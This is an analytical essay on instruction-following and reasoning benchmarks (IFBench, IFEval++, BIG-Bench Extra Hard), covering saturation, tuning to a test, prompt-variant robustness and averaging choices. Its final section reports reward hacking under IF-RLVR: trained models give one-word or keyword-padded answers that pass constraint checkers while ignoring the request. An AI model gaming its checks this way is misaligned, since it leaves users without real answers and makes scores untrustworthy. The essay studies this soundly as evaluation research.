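Before IF-RLVR, Tülu met 45% of the counting constraints but only 7% of the word constraints. Nemotron is much larger and a generation newer, but the four constraint groups with scores for both models rank in the same order. This suggests that some of the new constraints are harder than others, and that part of the gap between IFEval and IFBench comes from difficulty.

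However, familiarity may have helped models on the easier groups. One counting constraint sets a minimum and maximum number of words, much like IFEval's word limits, while no IFEval constraint resembles the one on prime word lengths. The copy score is also less reliable than the others because that group has only nine prompts.

Qwen, however, scored between 67% and 71% on all four groups after IF-RLVR from the base model, so constraints on words were no harder for it than counting. It had learned to reason before answering, which probably helps most when every word needs checking. So how hard a constraint is depends partly on whether the model can plan its answer.

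The score also depends on whether the model writes a new answer or rewrites an existing one. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, after IF-RLVR on ordinary prompts, scored 45.9% on the standard version of IFBench but 71.7% when it had to rewrite an existing answer. Both versions use constraints from the same list, so novelty can't easily explain the difference. A constraint may be easier to meet when the model doesn't have to work out the content at the same time. But the Qwen model trained from the base version did slightly worse at rewriting, so rewriting does not raise every model's score.

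### How new IFBench is after IFTrain

Pyatkin and colleagues describe IFTrain as separate from the constraints in IFBench, but some types in the two lists are very similar:

| IFTrain | IFBench |
|---|---|
| Put a keyword at a given position in a given sentence | The same |
| Include a palindrome | Include at least ten palindromes of five or more letters |
| Use one keyword once and another twice | Use four keywords once, twice, three times and five times |
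| Copy a span of text, located by character | Copy a span of text, located by word |

The rules in the first pair differ only slightly in wording. A model trained on IFTrain has therefore been trained on one IFBench type and on close relatives of several others. Most of the 58 types have no close match in IFTrain, so this overlap is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But IFBench is a weaker test of generalisation for a model trained on IFTrain than for one that has seen neither list.

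Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) found in *LIFT* that training on IFTrain barely improved scores on LIFT-Bench, a less similar test that they introduced. Its tasks require a structured document with constraints on particular sections, such as writing one section in German. Much of the score depends on what each section contains, as graded by an LLM judge, and IFTrain doesn't cover that. The result shows a limit to the benefits of IF-RLVR, but it doesn't show that models fail to generalise to other formal constraints.

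### Late 2026: saturation and training for the test

The best models have since closed most of the gap. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, removed IFBench from its overall index on 16 June 2026 because the benchmark no longer separated the leading models well enough. The company still tests new models on it, running 294 of the questions five times each, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In late November 2026, its *IFBench Benchmark* page had these models at the top:

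| Model | IFBench |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 (Medium) | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 (Reasoning) | 82.9% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 82.9% |

First and second place differ by about one question out of 294. The standard error from the choice of questions is about 2.2 points, so the order means little. MiniMax-M3 was also 16 points behind the leader on the company's overall index in June.

A model doesn't have to be large to reach this level. In March 2026, Yang and colleagues reported a score of 82.9% for Nemotron-Cascade 2, which has 30 billion parameters and uses three billion of them at a time. Nemotron 3 Nano, which NVIDIA built from the same pretrained model, scored 71.5%. Both models used the same data for training on constraints, so the 11-point difference must come from other parts of the training.

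That data includes IFTrain. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes 46,000 IFEval-style training tasks with constraints from "the IFBench training set". *Nemotron-Cascade* also used the IF-RLVR data that Pyatkin and colleagues released. So IFTrain, like IFEval's list, has become standard training material, as its creators intended.

Researchers still treat the 58 test types as unseen. For example, *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* (2026) uses IFBench as its main test because IFBench's types differ from those in the training data, and it uses IFEval to measure performance on familiar types. None of these reports describes training on the 58 types.

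Developers can still tune a model to IFBench without doing so. Yang and colleagues, for example, trained instruction following only in their model's reasoning mode, partly because this gave higher scores on benchmarks such as IFBench. Developers have a strong incentive to tune for it because, as Yoon and colleagues point out, several reports on leading models use only IFBench to measure instruction following.

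IFBench scores can also improve through quite different training. Mehta and Chen trained Nemotron 3.5 Super on professional and personal requests with detailed requirements, using an LLM judge for the reward. The share of IFBench constraints it met rose from 72.3% to 76.8%. They found no run of 13 words shared by the training text and IFBench, so leaked prompts are an unlikely explanation. Scores on the word constraints improved most, by 8.6 points, while scores on the copying constraints did not improve.

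Some of that gain came from avoiding formats that the checkers reject. Mehta and Chen examined three prompts that the original model had failed in all eight attempts and the trained model usually passed. In each case, the original model had used formatting that the checker did not accept, such as list numbers or bold type. After training, the share of answers with unrequested bold type fell from 17.1% to 5.8%.

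The same caution backfired on a constraint that asks for "stairs", with each line indented further than the one before. The trained model more often put the lines in a code block, a common way to preserve spacing. But the marks that open and close the block are not indented, so the checker failed answers that a reader might well have seen as stairs. The share of attempts that met this constraint fell from 56.9% to 33.3%.

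## IFEval++: the same rule in ten slightly different prompts

In a December 2025 study, Dong and colleagues found that even the best models often pass an IFEval prompt but fail a close variant of it. Unlike IFBench, their benchmark IFEval++ keeps IFEval's 25 types of constraint and makes small changes to the prompts.

### A pilot with word limits

The study began with 48 IFEval prompts that set a length in words. GPT-5-mini turned each into a template with two blanks, one for the relation ("at least", "at most" or "around") and one for the number. A program then filled in every multiple of ten from 50 to 800, which makes 76 numbers:

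48 prompts × 3 relations × 76 numbers = 10,944 prompts

Qwen3-8B's success rate rose and fell sharply as the number changed, most of all with "around", which sets both a minimum and a maximum length. Even a change from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many prompts fail. The new limit is looser, so extra difficulty can't explain these failures. The model must have written longer answers because of a trivial change in the prompt. Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large, was unstable in the same way.

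### Three kinds of variant

IFEval++ has the same 541 test cases as IFEval, after corrections. Each case now consists of the original prompt and nine variants, which makes 5,410 prompts in all. A language model wrote three variants of each kind, as in this case about a blog post on sleeping well:

| Version | What the prompt asks for | Checker's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A blog post of at least 400 words | At least 400 |
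| Rewording | A "blog-style article" that "should be at least 400 words long" | At least 400 |
| Added constraint | The original, plus plain text with a blank line between paragraphs | At least 400 |
| Changed number | A blog post of "around 450 words" | Around 450 |

The checker ignores the added constraint, whose only purpose is to test whether it distracts the model from the word limit. Some constraints, such as answering in JSON, have no number to change, so the language model kept the constraint and changed the task.

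Automatic rewriting can break a test case, as it seems to have done in the original IFEval. Dong and colleagues therefore had GPT-5-mini screen every variant. It received the prompt, the settings and the checker's code, and had to reject the variant unless it met three conditions:

- The prompt states every requirement in the settings.
- An answer in the requested format can pass the code.
- Nothing else in the prompt contradicts the constraints.

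The researchers refined this filter on 900 prompts with planted errors and it caught 898 of them. It then caught 2,997 of 3,000 new prompts with planted errors. Planted errors may be easier to spot than accidental ones, however, and even a low rate of missed errors could affect many test cases. If 1% of the variants were impossible to pass and were spread randomly across the test cases, about 9% of the cases would contain at least one. GPT-5 passed all ten prompts in 78.4% of the cases, so at most the other 21.6% can contain an impossible prompt.

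### Ten variants and ten repeats

The benchmark's metric, reliable@k, gives credit for a test case only if the model passes all k of its prompts:

reliable@k = test cases with all k prompts passed / 541

With k = 1, only the original prompt counts and the metric equals IFEval's prompt-level strict accuracy.

A similar metric, pass^k, comes from *τ-bench* (2024), which tests models that act as customer-service agents and use software tools to carry out requests. Pass^k is the chance that a model succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. The attempts differ because language models normally choose each token partly at random. For reliable@k, Dong and colleagues by default had models always choose the most probable token. Repeating a prompt should then give the same answer, so any difference between the answers to two variants should come from the prompts.

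They also measured pass^10 for four models, with random sampling switched on:

| Model | IFEval accuracy | Ten repeats of one prompt (pass^10) | Ten different prompts (reliable@10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

Both metrics require ten passes out of ten, but every model's score fell more on prompt variants than on repeats of the same prompt. Llama's score fell 6.5 points on the repeats and 21.1 on the variants. For the Qwen models, the drop on the repeats was a little over half the drop on the variants. These ratios are rough because the two tests used different sampling settings.

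### Results for 46 models

Dong and colleagues tested 20 proprietary and 26 open models. The middle columns below show how often a model passed the original prompt and all three variants of one kind:

| Model | IFEval | Rewording | Added constraint | Changed number or task | All ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
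| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

GPT-5 had the smallest relative fall, 18.3%, and Qwen3-0.6B had the largest, 61.8%. Rewording lowered scores the least, but in about 30 test cases GPT-5 passed the original prompt and failed at least one of three prompts that asked for the same thing in other words.

The stricter metric also separates models with nearly equal IFEval scores. GPT-5 and the runner-up on IFEval were 0.3 points apart on that benchmark, but about six points apart on reliable@10.

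Some rankings also changed. Among the open models, Gemma 3 27B rose from 17th on IFEval to 7th on reliable@10, overtaking Qwen3-8B, which had scored three points higher on IFEval. The ten-place rise overstates the change, because only about four points separated 6th place from 17th on IFEval. Gemma's lead over Qwen3-8B on reliable@10 is also only 2.8 points, and its score of 61.6% has a standard error of about 2.1 points.

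IFEval++ has ten times as many prompts as IFEval but still has 541 test cases, so its ranking of models is not ten times as precise. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates the noise between attempts at one task from the differences between tasks. More attempts reduce only the noise, so it takes more tasks to reduce the uncertainty about how a model would do on other tasks.

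### How much of the fall comes from the metric

An all-or-nothing score would fall even if the variants were no harder than the originals. If GPT-5 passed each prompt independently 95.9% of the time, it would pass all ten in about 66% of test cases (0.959¹⁰). Its actual score was 78.4%, so its failures must cluster in certain cases.

A count of failures makes this clearer. A pass rate of 95.9% on all 5,410 prompts would mean about 222 failures. The score depends on how they are distributed:

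| Distribution of 222 failures | Test cases with a failure | reliable@10 |
|---|---|---|
| One per test case | 222 | 59% |
| At random | about 185 | 66% |
| GPT-5's actual score | 117 | 78.4% |
| Up to ten per test case | 23 | 96% |

The variants are probably somewhat harder than the originals, so GPT-5's true number of failures is probably above 222, which would make the clustering even stronger.

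We would expect clustering if some test cases are harder than others. Suppose a model never fails in three quarters of the cases and passes each prompt in the remaining quarter 84% of the time. It would average 96% and pass all ten prompts in 79% of the cases, which is close to GPT-5's result. You couldn't tell from the average alone that all of the model's failures were in a quarter of the cases.

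The results by constraint type fit this picture. The percentages that Dong and colleagues report for GPT-5 correspond to these counts:

| Constraint | Prompts failed | Test cases with a failure | Expected if failures were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commas | 4 of 560 | 4 of 56 | 4 |
| JSON format | 19 of 170 | 8 of 17 | 12 |
| All capitals | 49 of 250 | 14 of 25 | 22 |

The comma failures look like isolated slips, while the others are concentrated in particular cases. The result for capitals is odd because writing in capitals should be easy for GPT-5. Dong and colleagues suggest that models may not have properly learned which tokens contain lower-case letters. But the checker also requires the text to be in English, and it would reject correct answers if it sometimes misjudged the language of text in capitals.

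The inconsistency is real despite the clustering. A perfectly consistent model would pass either all ten prompts in a case or none, so its score would not fall. GPT-5 passed the original prompt but failed at least one variant in 17.5% of the test cases. However, the metric exaggerates how often a user would notice, because it counts one failure in ten the same as ten failures.

Part of the fall also reflects harder prompts. The instructions for changing a number or task told the language model to make the new version "more challenging". Adding a constraint can also make the others harder to meet, as in Vasileva's tests. The rewordings avoid both problems, so they are the clearest evidence of inconsistency. They account for a 5.5-point fall for GPT-5 across three variants.

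### Stable averages and unstable answers

Other studies found different effects from rewording prompts. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), a language model rewrote IFEval's prompts to separate the request from the constraints, and a baseline model's average score fell only from 78.3% to 77.5%. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) used three rewordings of each of 200 IFEval prompts and reports a notable drop for a reasoning model.

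*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the sensitivity to prompt wording in earlier research came from the scoring. The researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2 9B scored from 25% to 90% with option scoring, depending on the template. When an LLM judge graded written answers instead, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point. Scores on the MATH problems were stable even with rule-based scoring, because the checker recognises equivalent expressions.

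This objection applies only partly to IFEval++, because its constraints concern the exact form of an answer. But answers to some variants may fail strict scoring only because the new wording leads the model to use more bold type or a chattier opening. Loose scores for the same answers would help show how often this happens.

In the same study, human annotators graded the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. An average score can stay flat even when many individual answers change, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others.

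Some measures of robustness miss such changes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide an agent's average score on reworded prompts by its score on the originals. If a model fails ten new tasks after rewording but passes ten it had failed before, the ratio is still 1. Their separate measure of consistency over repeated runs does work task by task:

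consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task. The formula gives 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. By contrast, reliable@k is 0 for a model that fails every time, so it measures both ability and consistency, which makes progress hard to interpret. OpenAI's models went from 27.9% to 78.4% on reliable@10 in about two years, but higher accuracy alone would have raised their scores. With measures meant to be independent of accuracy, Rabanser and colleagues found only small improvements in reliability across 15 models.

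### Which remedies worked

If a system could predict which prompts a model will fail, it could reword them before the model answers. Dong and colleagues tried three predictors on two Qwen models and measured each by the chance that it ranks a prompt the model will pass above one it will fail. Guessing scores 0.5. The models' stated confidence scored 0.52 to 0.55, and a measure of how familiar the prompt's text was to the model did no better. A simple classifier that used the model's internal activations from before the model began to answer reached 0.76, which is useful but far from dependable.

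Telling a model that it was highly skilled at following instructions did not help. Adding invented user profiles to the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) sometimes lowered reliable@10, by up to 8.2%.

Training had a larger effect, raising Qwen2.5-7B's reliable@10 score from 34.8% to above 45%. The training data were further variants of IFEval's prompts, with answers from Llama 3.3 70B that had passed the checkers. Training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions, slightly lowered the score. But the IFEval variants came from the same test cases as IFEval++, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so the gain could be largely overfitting to the benchmark. A test on variants of test cases the model hadn't trained on would be more convincing.

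Longer reasoning usually helped, especially for GPT-5-mini, although it made Qwen3-32B worse. The most effective method was to generate several answers to each prompt and keep one that passed. With three attempts per prompt, Qwen3-4B scored higher than Llama 3.3 70B, which had one attempt. Gains levelled off at around 12 attempts.

This method needs a checker when the model is in use. In the experiment, a test case counted as a success if every prompt had at least one passing answer, so the selection was as good as the grading program. A real system would first have to work out the constraints from the user's message and write code to check them.

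## BIG-Bench Extra Hard: a harder task in place of each old one

After the strongest models passed 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, Kazemi and colleagues at Google DeepMind released BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) in February 2025. Each of its 23 new tasks replaces one from the older suite and tests a similar skill, but is much harder. Every task has 200 questions except the one on ambiguous pronouns, which has 120, for a total of 4,520. A mini version has 20 questions from each task, or 460 in all.

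The questions are roughly 4,200 characters long, which is more than a page of text and about six times the length of the old ones. Models also write answers about seven times as long as those they wrote for the old questions.

### Old and new versions of a task

In the Boolean expressions task, making the old formulas longer did not make them harder, because the model solved them with Python, which evaluates a long formula as easily as a short one. Kazemi and colleagues therefore replaced some of the Trues and Falses with statements that the model has to judge for itself. A short expression in the new style might be:

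> not (8 × 6 is greater than 50) and (the capital of Canada is Ottawa)

Since 8 × 6 is 48, the first statement is false and "not" makes it true. The second is also true, so the whole expression is true. Both statements are easy to judge, but Python cannot evaluate the one about Canada. The benchmark's expressions are far longer. Each question has five of them, only one of which is true, so the chance baseline falls from 50% to 20%.

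The new geometric shapes task breaks some lines into shorter pieces, so that counting the drawing commands no longer identifies the shape. A triangle with each side split in two has six line commands, the same number as an ordinary hexagon, so the model has to work out which pieces lie on the same line. Extra commands can also add other shapes, some of which have no name.

The new sarcasm task, SARC Triples, replaces pairs of nearly identical sentences with real comments from Reddit, whose users often mark their own sarcasm with "/s". The model sees three posts, each with a reply, and must decide whether each reply is sarcastic. It gets credit only if all three decisions are right, so guessing succeeds one time in eight instead of one in two. Unlike the other two tasks, this one doesn't require longer calculations. Most of its added difficulty comes from messier text and stricter scoring.

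Other replacements changed the old tasks in different ways:

| Old task | New task | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Object counting | Long lists, mixed with things that belong to other people |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Multi-step arithmetic | Invented operators, some of them defined through others |
| Temporal sequences | Temporal sequences | Several people's calendars, from which the model must plan a meeting |
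| Penguins in a table | Buggy tables | A table with errors, plus a description of how to undo them |
| Reasoning about coloured objects | Object properties | A collection that changes many times before the question |
| Hyperbaton | Hyperbaton | An invented adjective order that the model must infer from examples |
| Ruin names | New Yorker Cartoon Caption | Ten captions for a described cartoon, one of which people rated funniest |
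| Causal judgement | Causal understanding | Added questions about necessary and sufficient causes |

### Hardening each task against two models

To restore the difficulty that the older suite had lost, Kazemi and colleagues used two reference models, both from Google. One was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and the other was an experimental Gemini model trained to reason at length before answering. The procedure for each task was a loop:

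1. Draft a harder version of the task.
2. Run both reference models on it.
3. If either scores 70% or more, look at how it solved the questions, change the task and return to step 2.
4. Stop when both are below 70%.

The researchers noticed the Python solutions through the third step. They would have missed them if they had followed a fixed procedure, such as tripling the length of every question.

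But the loop builds the reference models' weaknesses into the benchmark. If the two Gemini models were bad at, say, tracking changes to a collection, a task that required this would pass the 70% test quickly, while a task that exposed a weakness in another company's models might not. A model that fails in other ways could then get a better score than it deserves. Kazemi and colleagues reply that the finished tasks were also hard for other developers' models.

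That reply rules out the possibility that the benchmark is hard only for Gemini models, but a benchmark that is hard for every model can still be somewhat harder for one family. The effect on the rankings was probably modest, since a later Gemini model still came first among the general-purpose models.

The loop has another weakness, which the results from other companies can't address. It accepts a task when models score below 70%, even if the scores are low because some answers in the key are doubtful. This is unlikely to matter for tasks where a program computes the answer, but it might for captions and sarcasm, where the key depends on what people found funny or on whether a Reddit user added a label.

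### Two averages

A BBEH score can be either of two quite different numbers. The first is plain accuracy, also called the micro average, which is the number of correct answers divided by 4,520. The second is an adjusted harmonic mean of the task scores:

H = n / [1/(a₁ + 1) + 1/(a₂ + 1) + … + 1/(aₙ + 1)]

Here n is the number of tasks and each a is the score on one task in percent. The harmonic mean is low whenever any single score is low, so it favours models with some ability at every task. Kazemi and colleagues chose it because the benchmark is about general reasoning. They add 1 to each score because a score of 0% would otherwise cause a division by zero.

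Suppose a benchmark has three tasks. One model scores 50, 50 and 50, and another scores 98, 50 and 2. Both have an ordinary average of 50, but their adjusted harmonic means are far apart:

3 / (1/51 + 1/51 + 1/51) = 51

3 / (1/99 + 1/51 + 1/3) ≈ 8.3

The added 1 also shifts the scale, so a model that got everything wrong would score 1 and a perfect one would score 101. This makes little difference for strong models but more for weak ones, whose scores are often below 5.

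The two averages can rank the same models differently, as the results from early 2025 show:

| Model | Plain accuracy | Adjusted harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 54.2% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 34.9% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.9% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 6.0% |
| Random guessing | 8.4% | 2.4% |

DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash by 11 percentage points in the share of questions answered correctly, but its harmonic mean is lower. This is because R1 scored zero on two tasks, object properties and temporal sequences, while Gemini got at least one question right on every task. Each zero adds 1/(0 + 1), or 1, to the sum in the denominator. R1's sum is about 3.4, so two of the 23 tasks account for well over half of it.

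If R1 had answered ten of the 200 questions correctly on each of those two tasks, its plain accuracy would have risen by only 0.4 points, but its harmonic mean would have almost doubled, to more than 13, and it would have overtaken Gemini. Penalising a model that cannot do a task at all is reasonable, but the penalty depends heavily on whether the model scores 0% or 5%, and a formatting habit or a limit on output length can determine which score it gets.

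The mini version makes this worse. A model that can solve 5% of a task's questions will get all 20 of that task's questions in the mini set wrong about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and its harmonic mean then falls sharply by chance. Plain accuracy is much steadier. At a score near 50%, its standard error is about 2.3 points on the mini set and 0.7 on the full one, assuming the questions are independent.

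Small models can score above chance on one average and below it on the other. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* reports that Llama-3.1 8B has a plain accuracy of 7.9%, slightly worse than random guessing, and a harmonic mean of 3.1%, slightly better. The plain accuracy is below chance partly because the program could not extract an answer from many of the outputs, whereas a random guesser always gives one. The harmonic mean may be above chance because the model got a few answers right on tasks where random guessing scores zero.

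A program can also beat random guessing without reading the questions, by always giving a task's most common answer. In *ReSyn*, an ordinary model with about seven billion parameters scored below this baseline. Training on automatically generated reasoning problems raised the model's accuracy by only three points, to 14.29%, which is a relative gain of about 27%.

### What reasoning models gained in 2025

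On the harmonic mean, the best general-purpose model of early 2025 scored 9.8% and the best reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 44.8%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the scores on individual tasks show what the extra reasoning was good for. GPT-4o, from the same company, is the natural comparison:

| Task | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | 6.5% | 90.0% |
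| Multi-step arithmetic | 5.0% | 73.0% |
| Temporal sequences | 0.0% | 68.5% |
| Buggy tables | 0.5% | 59.5% |
| Disambiguation QA | 51.7% | 58.3% |
| Causal understanding | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Sarcasm (SARC Triples) | 38.5% | 24.0% |
| Cartoon captions | 23.0% | 16.0% |

The gains were very large on counting, planning and arithmetic, where a fixed procedure leads to the answer and the main difficulty is carrying it out without error. There was no gain on causation, and o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on humour and sarcasm. Writing out the steps had helped on much the same kinds of task in BIG-Bench Hard.

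The drop on captions could be luck, since seven points on 200 questions is less than two standard errors, but the drop on sarcasm is too large for that. The sarcasm drop is smaller when measured per reply. If a model judges each reply correctly with probability q, independently of the others, it gets all three right with probability q³. GPT-4o's 38.5% then corresponds to a q of about 73%, and o3-mini's 24% to about 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so o3-mini could still tell sarcasm from sincerity to some extent.

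The decline may be due to o3-mini's size rather than its reasoning. As its name suggests, o3-mini is a small model, and small models tend to know less about the world and how people talk. A cleaner test would compare one model with its reasoning switched on and off.

The low scores may also be partly due to the answer keys. The calendar problems have one correct set of free slots, but two people with a good sense of humour can prefer different captions. Even a sensible reader probably couldn't reach 100% on the more subjective tasks, and might fall far short on captions. Part of the gap between o3-mini and a perfect score is therefore not a failure of reasoning.

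How much this matters depends on the choice of average. If o3-mini had doubled its caption score from 16% to 32%, its harmonic mean would have risen by about 2.6 points and its plain accuracy by 0.7. Raising its object counting score from 90% to 100% would have added only 0.1 points to the harmonic mean and 0.4 to plain accuracy. A developer who wants a higher harmonic mean therefore has good reason to work on the softer tasks, though a model can reach a high plain accuracy without doing well on them.

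### Scores in 2026

Google DeepMind reports plain accuracy for its Gemma 4 models, which came out in 2026:

| Model | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 74.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 64.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 33.1% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 21.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 19.3% |

These figures should be compared with o3-mini's 54.2%, which is also a micro average, rather than its better-known 44.8%. Gemma 4 31B is therefore 20 points ahead of the best model of early 2025, and Gemma 4 12B is roughly level with it. Using the 44.8% would inflate the 31B model's lead to 30 points. This is an easy mistake to make because the model's download page, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, lists its 74.4% without saying which average it is. The technical report labels the figures "micro avg", and *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, also from 2026, gives both averages.

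Even with this correction, progress was fast. Gemma 4 E2B, with an effective 2.3 billion parameters, scored about as well as GPT-4o had a year earlier. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain much of the improvement. The data for Gemma 4's initial training end in January 2025, a month before BBEH came out, and Google DeepMind also filtered the data to remove benchmark questions. However, some of BBEH's material is older, including the Reddit comments.

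Google DeepMind does not break the scores down by task, so they can't show directly whether reasoning models still do badly on humour, sarcasm and causation. The totals don't settle it either. Captions, sarcasm, causal understanding and ambiguous pronouns make up only 720 of the 4,520 questions. On these, o3-mini got about 258 right, or 36%. The calculation below shows what Gemma 4 31B must have scored on the other 3,800 questions to reach its total of about 3,363 correct answers:

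| Score on the four softer tasks | Correct answers there | Required score on the other 19 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 88.5% |
| 36%, as for o3-mini | 258 | 81.7% |
| 70% | 504 | 75.2% |
| 100% | 720 | 69.6% |

Every row is arithmetically possible, so the 74.4% score could reflect no progress on the four softer tasks or a great deal. A model that matched o3-mini on those four and was perfect on everything else would score 89.8%, so only a plain accuracy above 89.8% would prove improvement on at least one of them.

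A jump in the total score can also come from a few tasks. The 20 points between o3-mini and Gemma 4 31B amount to about 913 questions, which is fewer than five full tasks contain. Questions within a task are very similar, so a model that learns to solve one may well solve most of the others. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *General365*, measured this similarity by pairing each question with its nearest neighbour in meaning and asking Gemini 3 Pro to rate how alike the two solutions were, from 0 to 5. The mean was 4.80 for BBEH, and 83.5% of the pairs got the maximum. For BBH the figures were 4.71 and 77.8%, so BBEH is, if anything, slightly more repetitive.

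General365, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues built as an alternative, averaged 2.16. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because they checked its diversity on only the 365 original problems and left out the 1,095 variants, which they designed to need the same reasoning as the originals. But the finding about BBEH doesn't depend on the comparison, and it means that the benchmark's 23 tasks are a better guide to how broadly it tests a model's reasoning than its 4,520 questions.

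### Does the split between formal and softer reasoning persist?

General365 provides some indirect evidence from newer models. Its problems require only school-level knowledge and fall into eight overlapping categories. Liu and colleagues tested 26 models and found that they were weakest at "optimal strategy" (finding the most efficient plan) and "semantic interference" (handling misleading information or rules that defy common sense). The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 62.8% overall, but 50.8% on optimal strategy and 55.7% on semantic interference.

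Three of the model families appear in both an ordinary and a reasoning version, which allows the cleaner comparison that GPT-4o and o3-mini could not provide. The table shows two of them:

| Category | DeepSeek-V3.2, ordinary | DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | Qwen3-Max, ordinary | Qwen3-Max, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal strategy | 22.5% | 48.3% | 40.8% | 48.3% |
| Implicit information | 29.6% | 52.3% | 48.1% | 60.0% |
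| Spatial and temporal | 26.1% | 45.1% | 33.2% | 51.4% |
| Complex constraints | 40.7% | 57.1% | 52.0% | 59.4% |
| Semantic interference | 37.1% | 49.2% | 47.7% | 46.2% |
| Overall | 37.6% | 54.9% | 48.5% | 57.2% |

In both of these families, reasoning helped least on semantic interference, out of all eight categories. Qwen3-Max's score there fell by 1.5 points, which is too small to count as a real decline. In the third family, LongCat-Flash, the newer of two reasoning versions scored 4.2 points higher in this category than the ordinary model, the second-smallest gain of the eight. Reasoning helped DeepSeek most on planning, which had also gained a great deal on BBEH in 2025.

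This resembles the old pattern, but semantic interference differs from humour and sarcasm because a problem with strange rules still has one provable answer. A model fails such a problem by relying on what is normally true. General365 has no category for jokes, tone or everyday judgements about who caused what.

*Seeing is Not Understanding* (2025) tests how well models understand emotions, including sarcasm, in combinations of images and text. Sarcasm was the hardest emotion for every model. On the most demanding kind of question about it, GPT-5 scored highest, at 0.63, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.27. Humour was relatively easy, at least on the simpler questions. This is consistent with the poor results on cartoon captions, because recognising that something is meant to be funny is much easier than predicting which of ten jokes people will like best.

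The evidence that the split persists is therefore suggestive for sarcasm and weak for humour and causation. A developer with a recent model could settle the question for BBEH by publishing the model's scores on each of the 23 tasks, which every run of the benchmark already produces.

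## What happens when the rule check becomes the training reward

IF-RLVR's checkers test only the constraints, so a model can earn the full reward for an answer that ignores the request. Researchers have since measured the damage, tried several fixes and built tests that also check the answer's content.

### How an empty answer earns full marks

Many constraints are easier to meet in a short answer. In one example from Yoon and colleagues, a user asks what a piece of Python code does and adds that no word may appear more than five times. A long explanation can break this limit with words like "the". After IF-RLVR training, a small model answered with the single word "config", which passes. An LLM judge rated it 1 out of 10 as an answer to the question. Before training, the same model wrote a short explanation that also passed, and the judge rated it 7.

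The GRPO formula shows how training can replace a better answer with a worse one that passes more often. Suppose a model writes four full explanations and four one-word answers to this prompt. All four one-word answers pass, but only one of the explanations does. The mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each passing answer gets an advantage of +0.77 and each failing answer gets −1.29. The explanations average −0.77 and the one-word answers +0.77, so training makes one-word answers more likely although no rule mentions length. Once every answer passes, the rewards are all equal and no longer push the model back toward explanations.

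Pyatkin and colleagues saw this in a model they had trained. In one prompt, a flower shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and sells 25 more a day for every yuan it takes off the price. The model has to find the most profitable price cut. For a cut of x yuan, the daily profit is (40 − x)(20 + 25x), which peaks at 10,404 yuan when x is 19.6. The response must also have at least 972 words, six highlighted passages, five uses of "interview", and the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder".

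Instead of attempting the problem, the trained model repeated the required keywords in bold, in a six-word pattern. Repeating the pattern 162 times is enough to reach the word limit. The constraints are strange, but a long, genuine solution with a few odd sentences would also have passed.

The model's answers to ordinary requests also got worse. AlpacaEval 2 uses an LLM judge to compare chatbots' answers to general requests with no added constraints. The DPO version of Tülu 3 8B fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on this benchmark after IF-RLVR. Its scores on school mathematics (GSM8K) and exam questions (MMLU) fell by only one to two points, and its BBH score hardly changed. The model seems to have kept most of its knowledge and reasoning but become worse at giving full, helpful answers.

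### Adding a second reward

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to repair this with a preference model, which is trained to predict which answers people would like. It gives each answer a score S, and the final reward F depends on both S and the checker reward V:

F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7  
F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7  
F = V if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is roughly the preference model's average score. With one constraint, a good answer that passes earns a reward of 2, a poor answer that passes earns 0.5, and any answer that fails earns 0. So an empty answer that passes still earns more than a good answer that fails.

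The repair worked in part:

| Tülu 3 8B (DPO version) | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before IF-RLVR | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checker reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checker and preference reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

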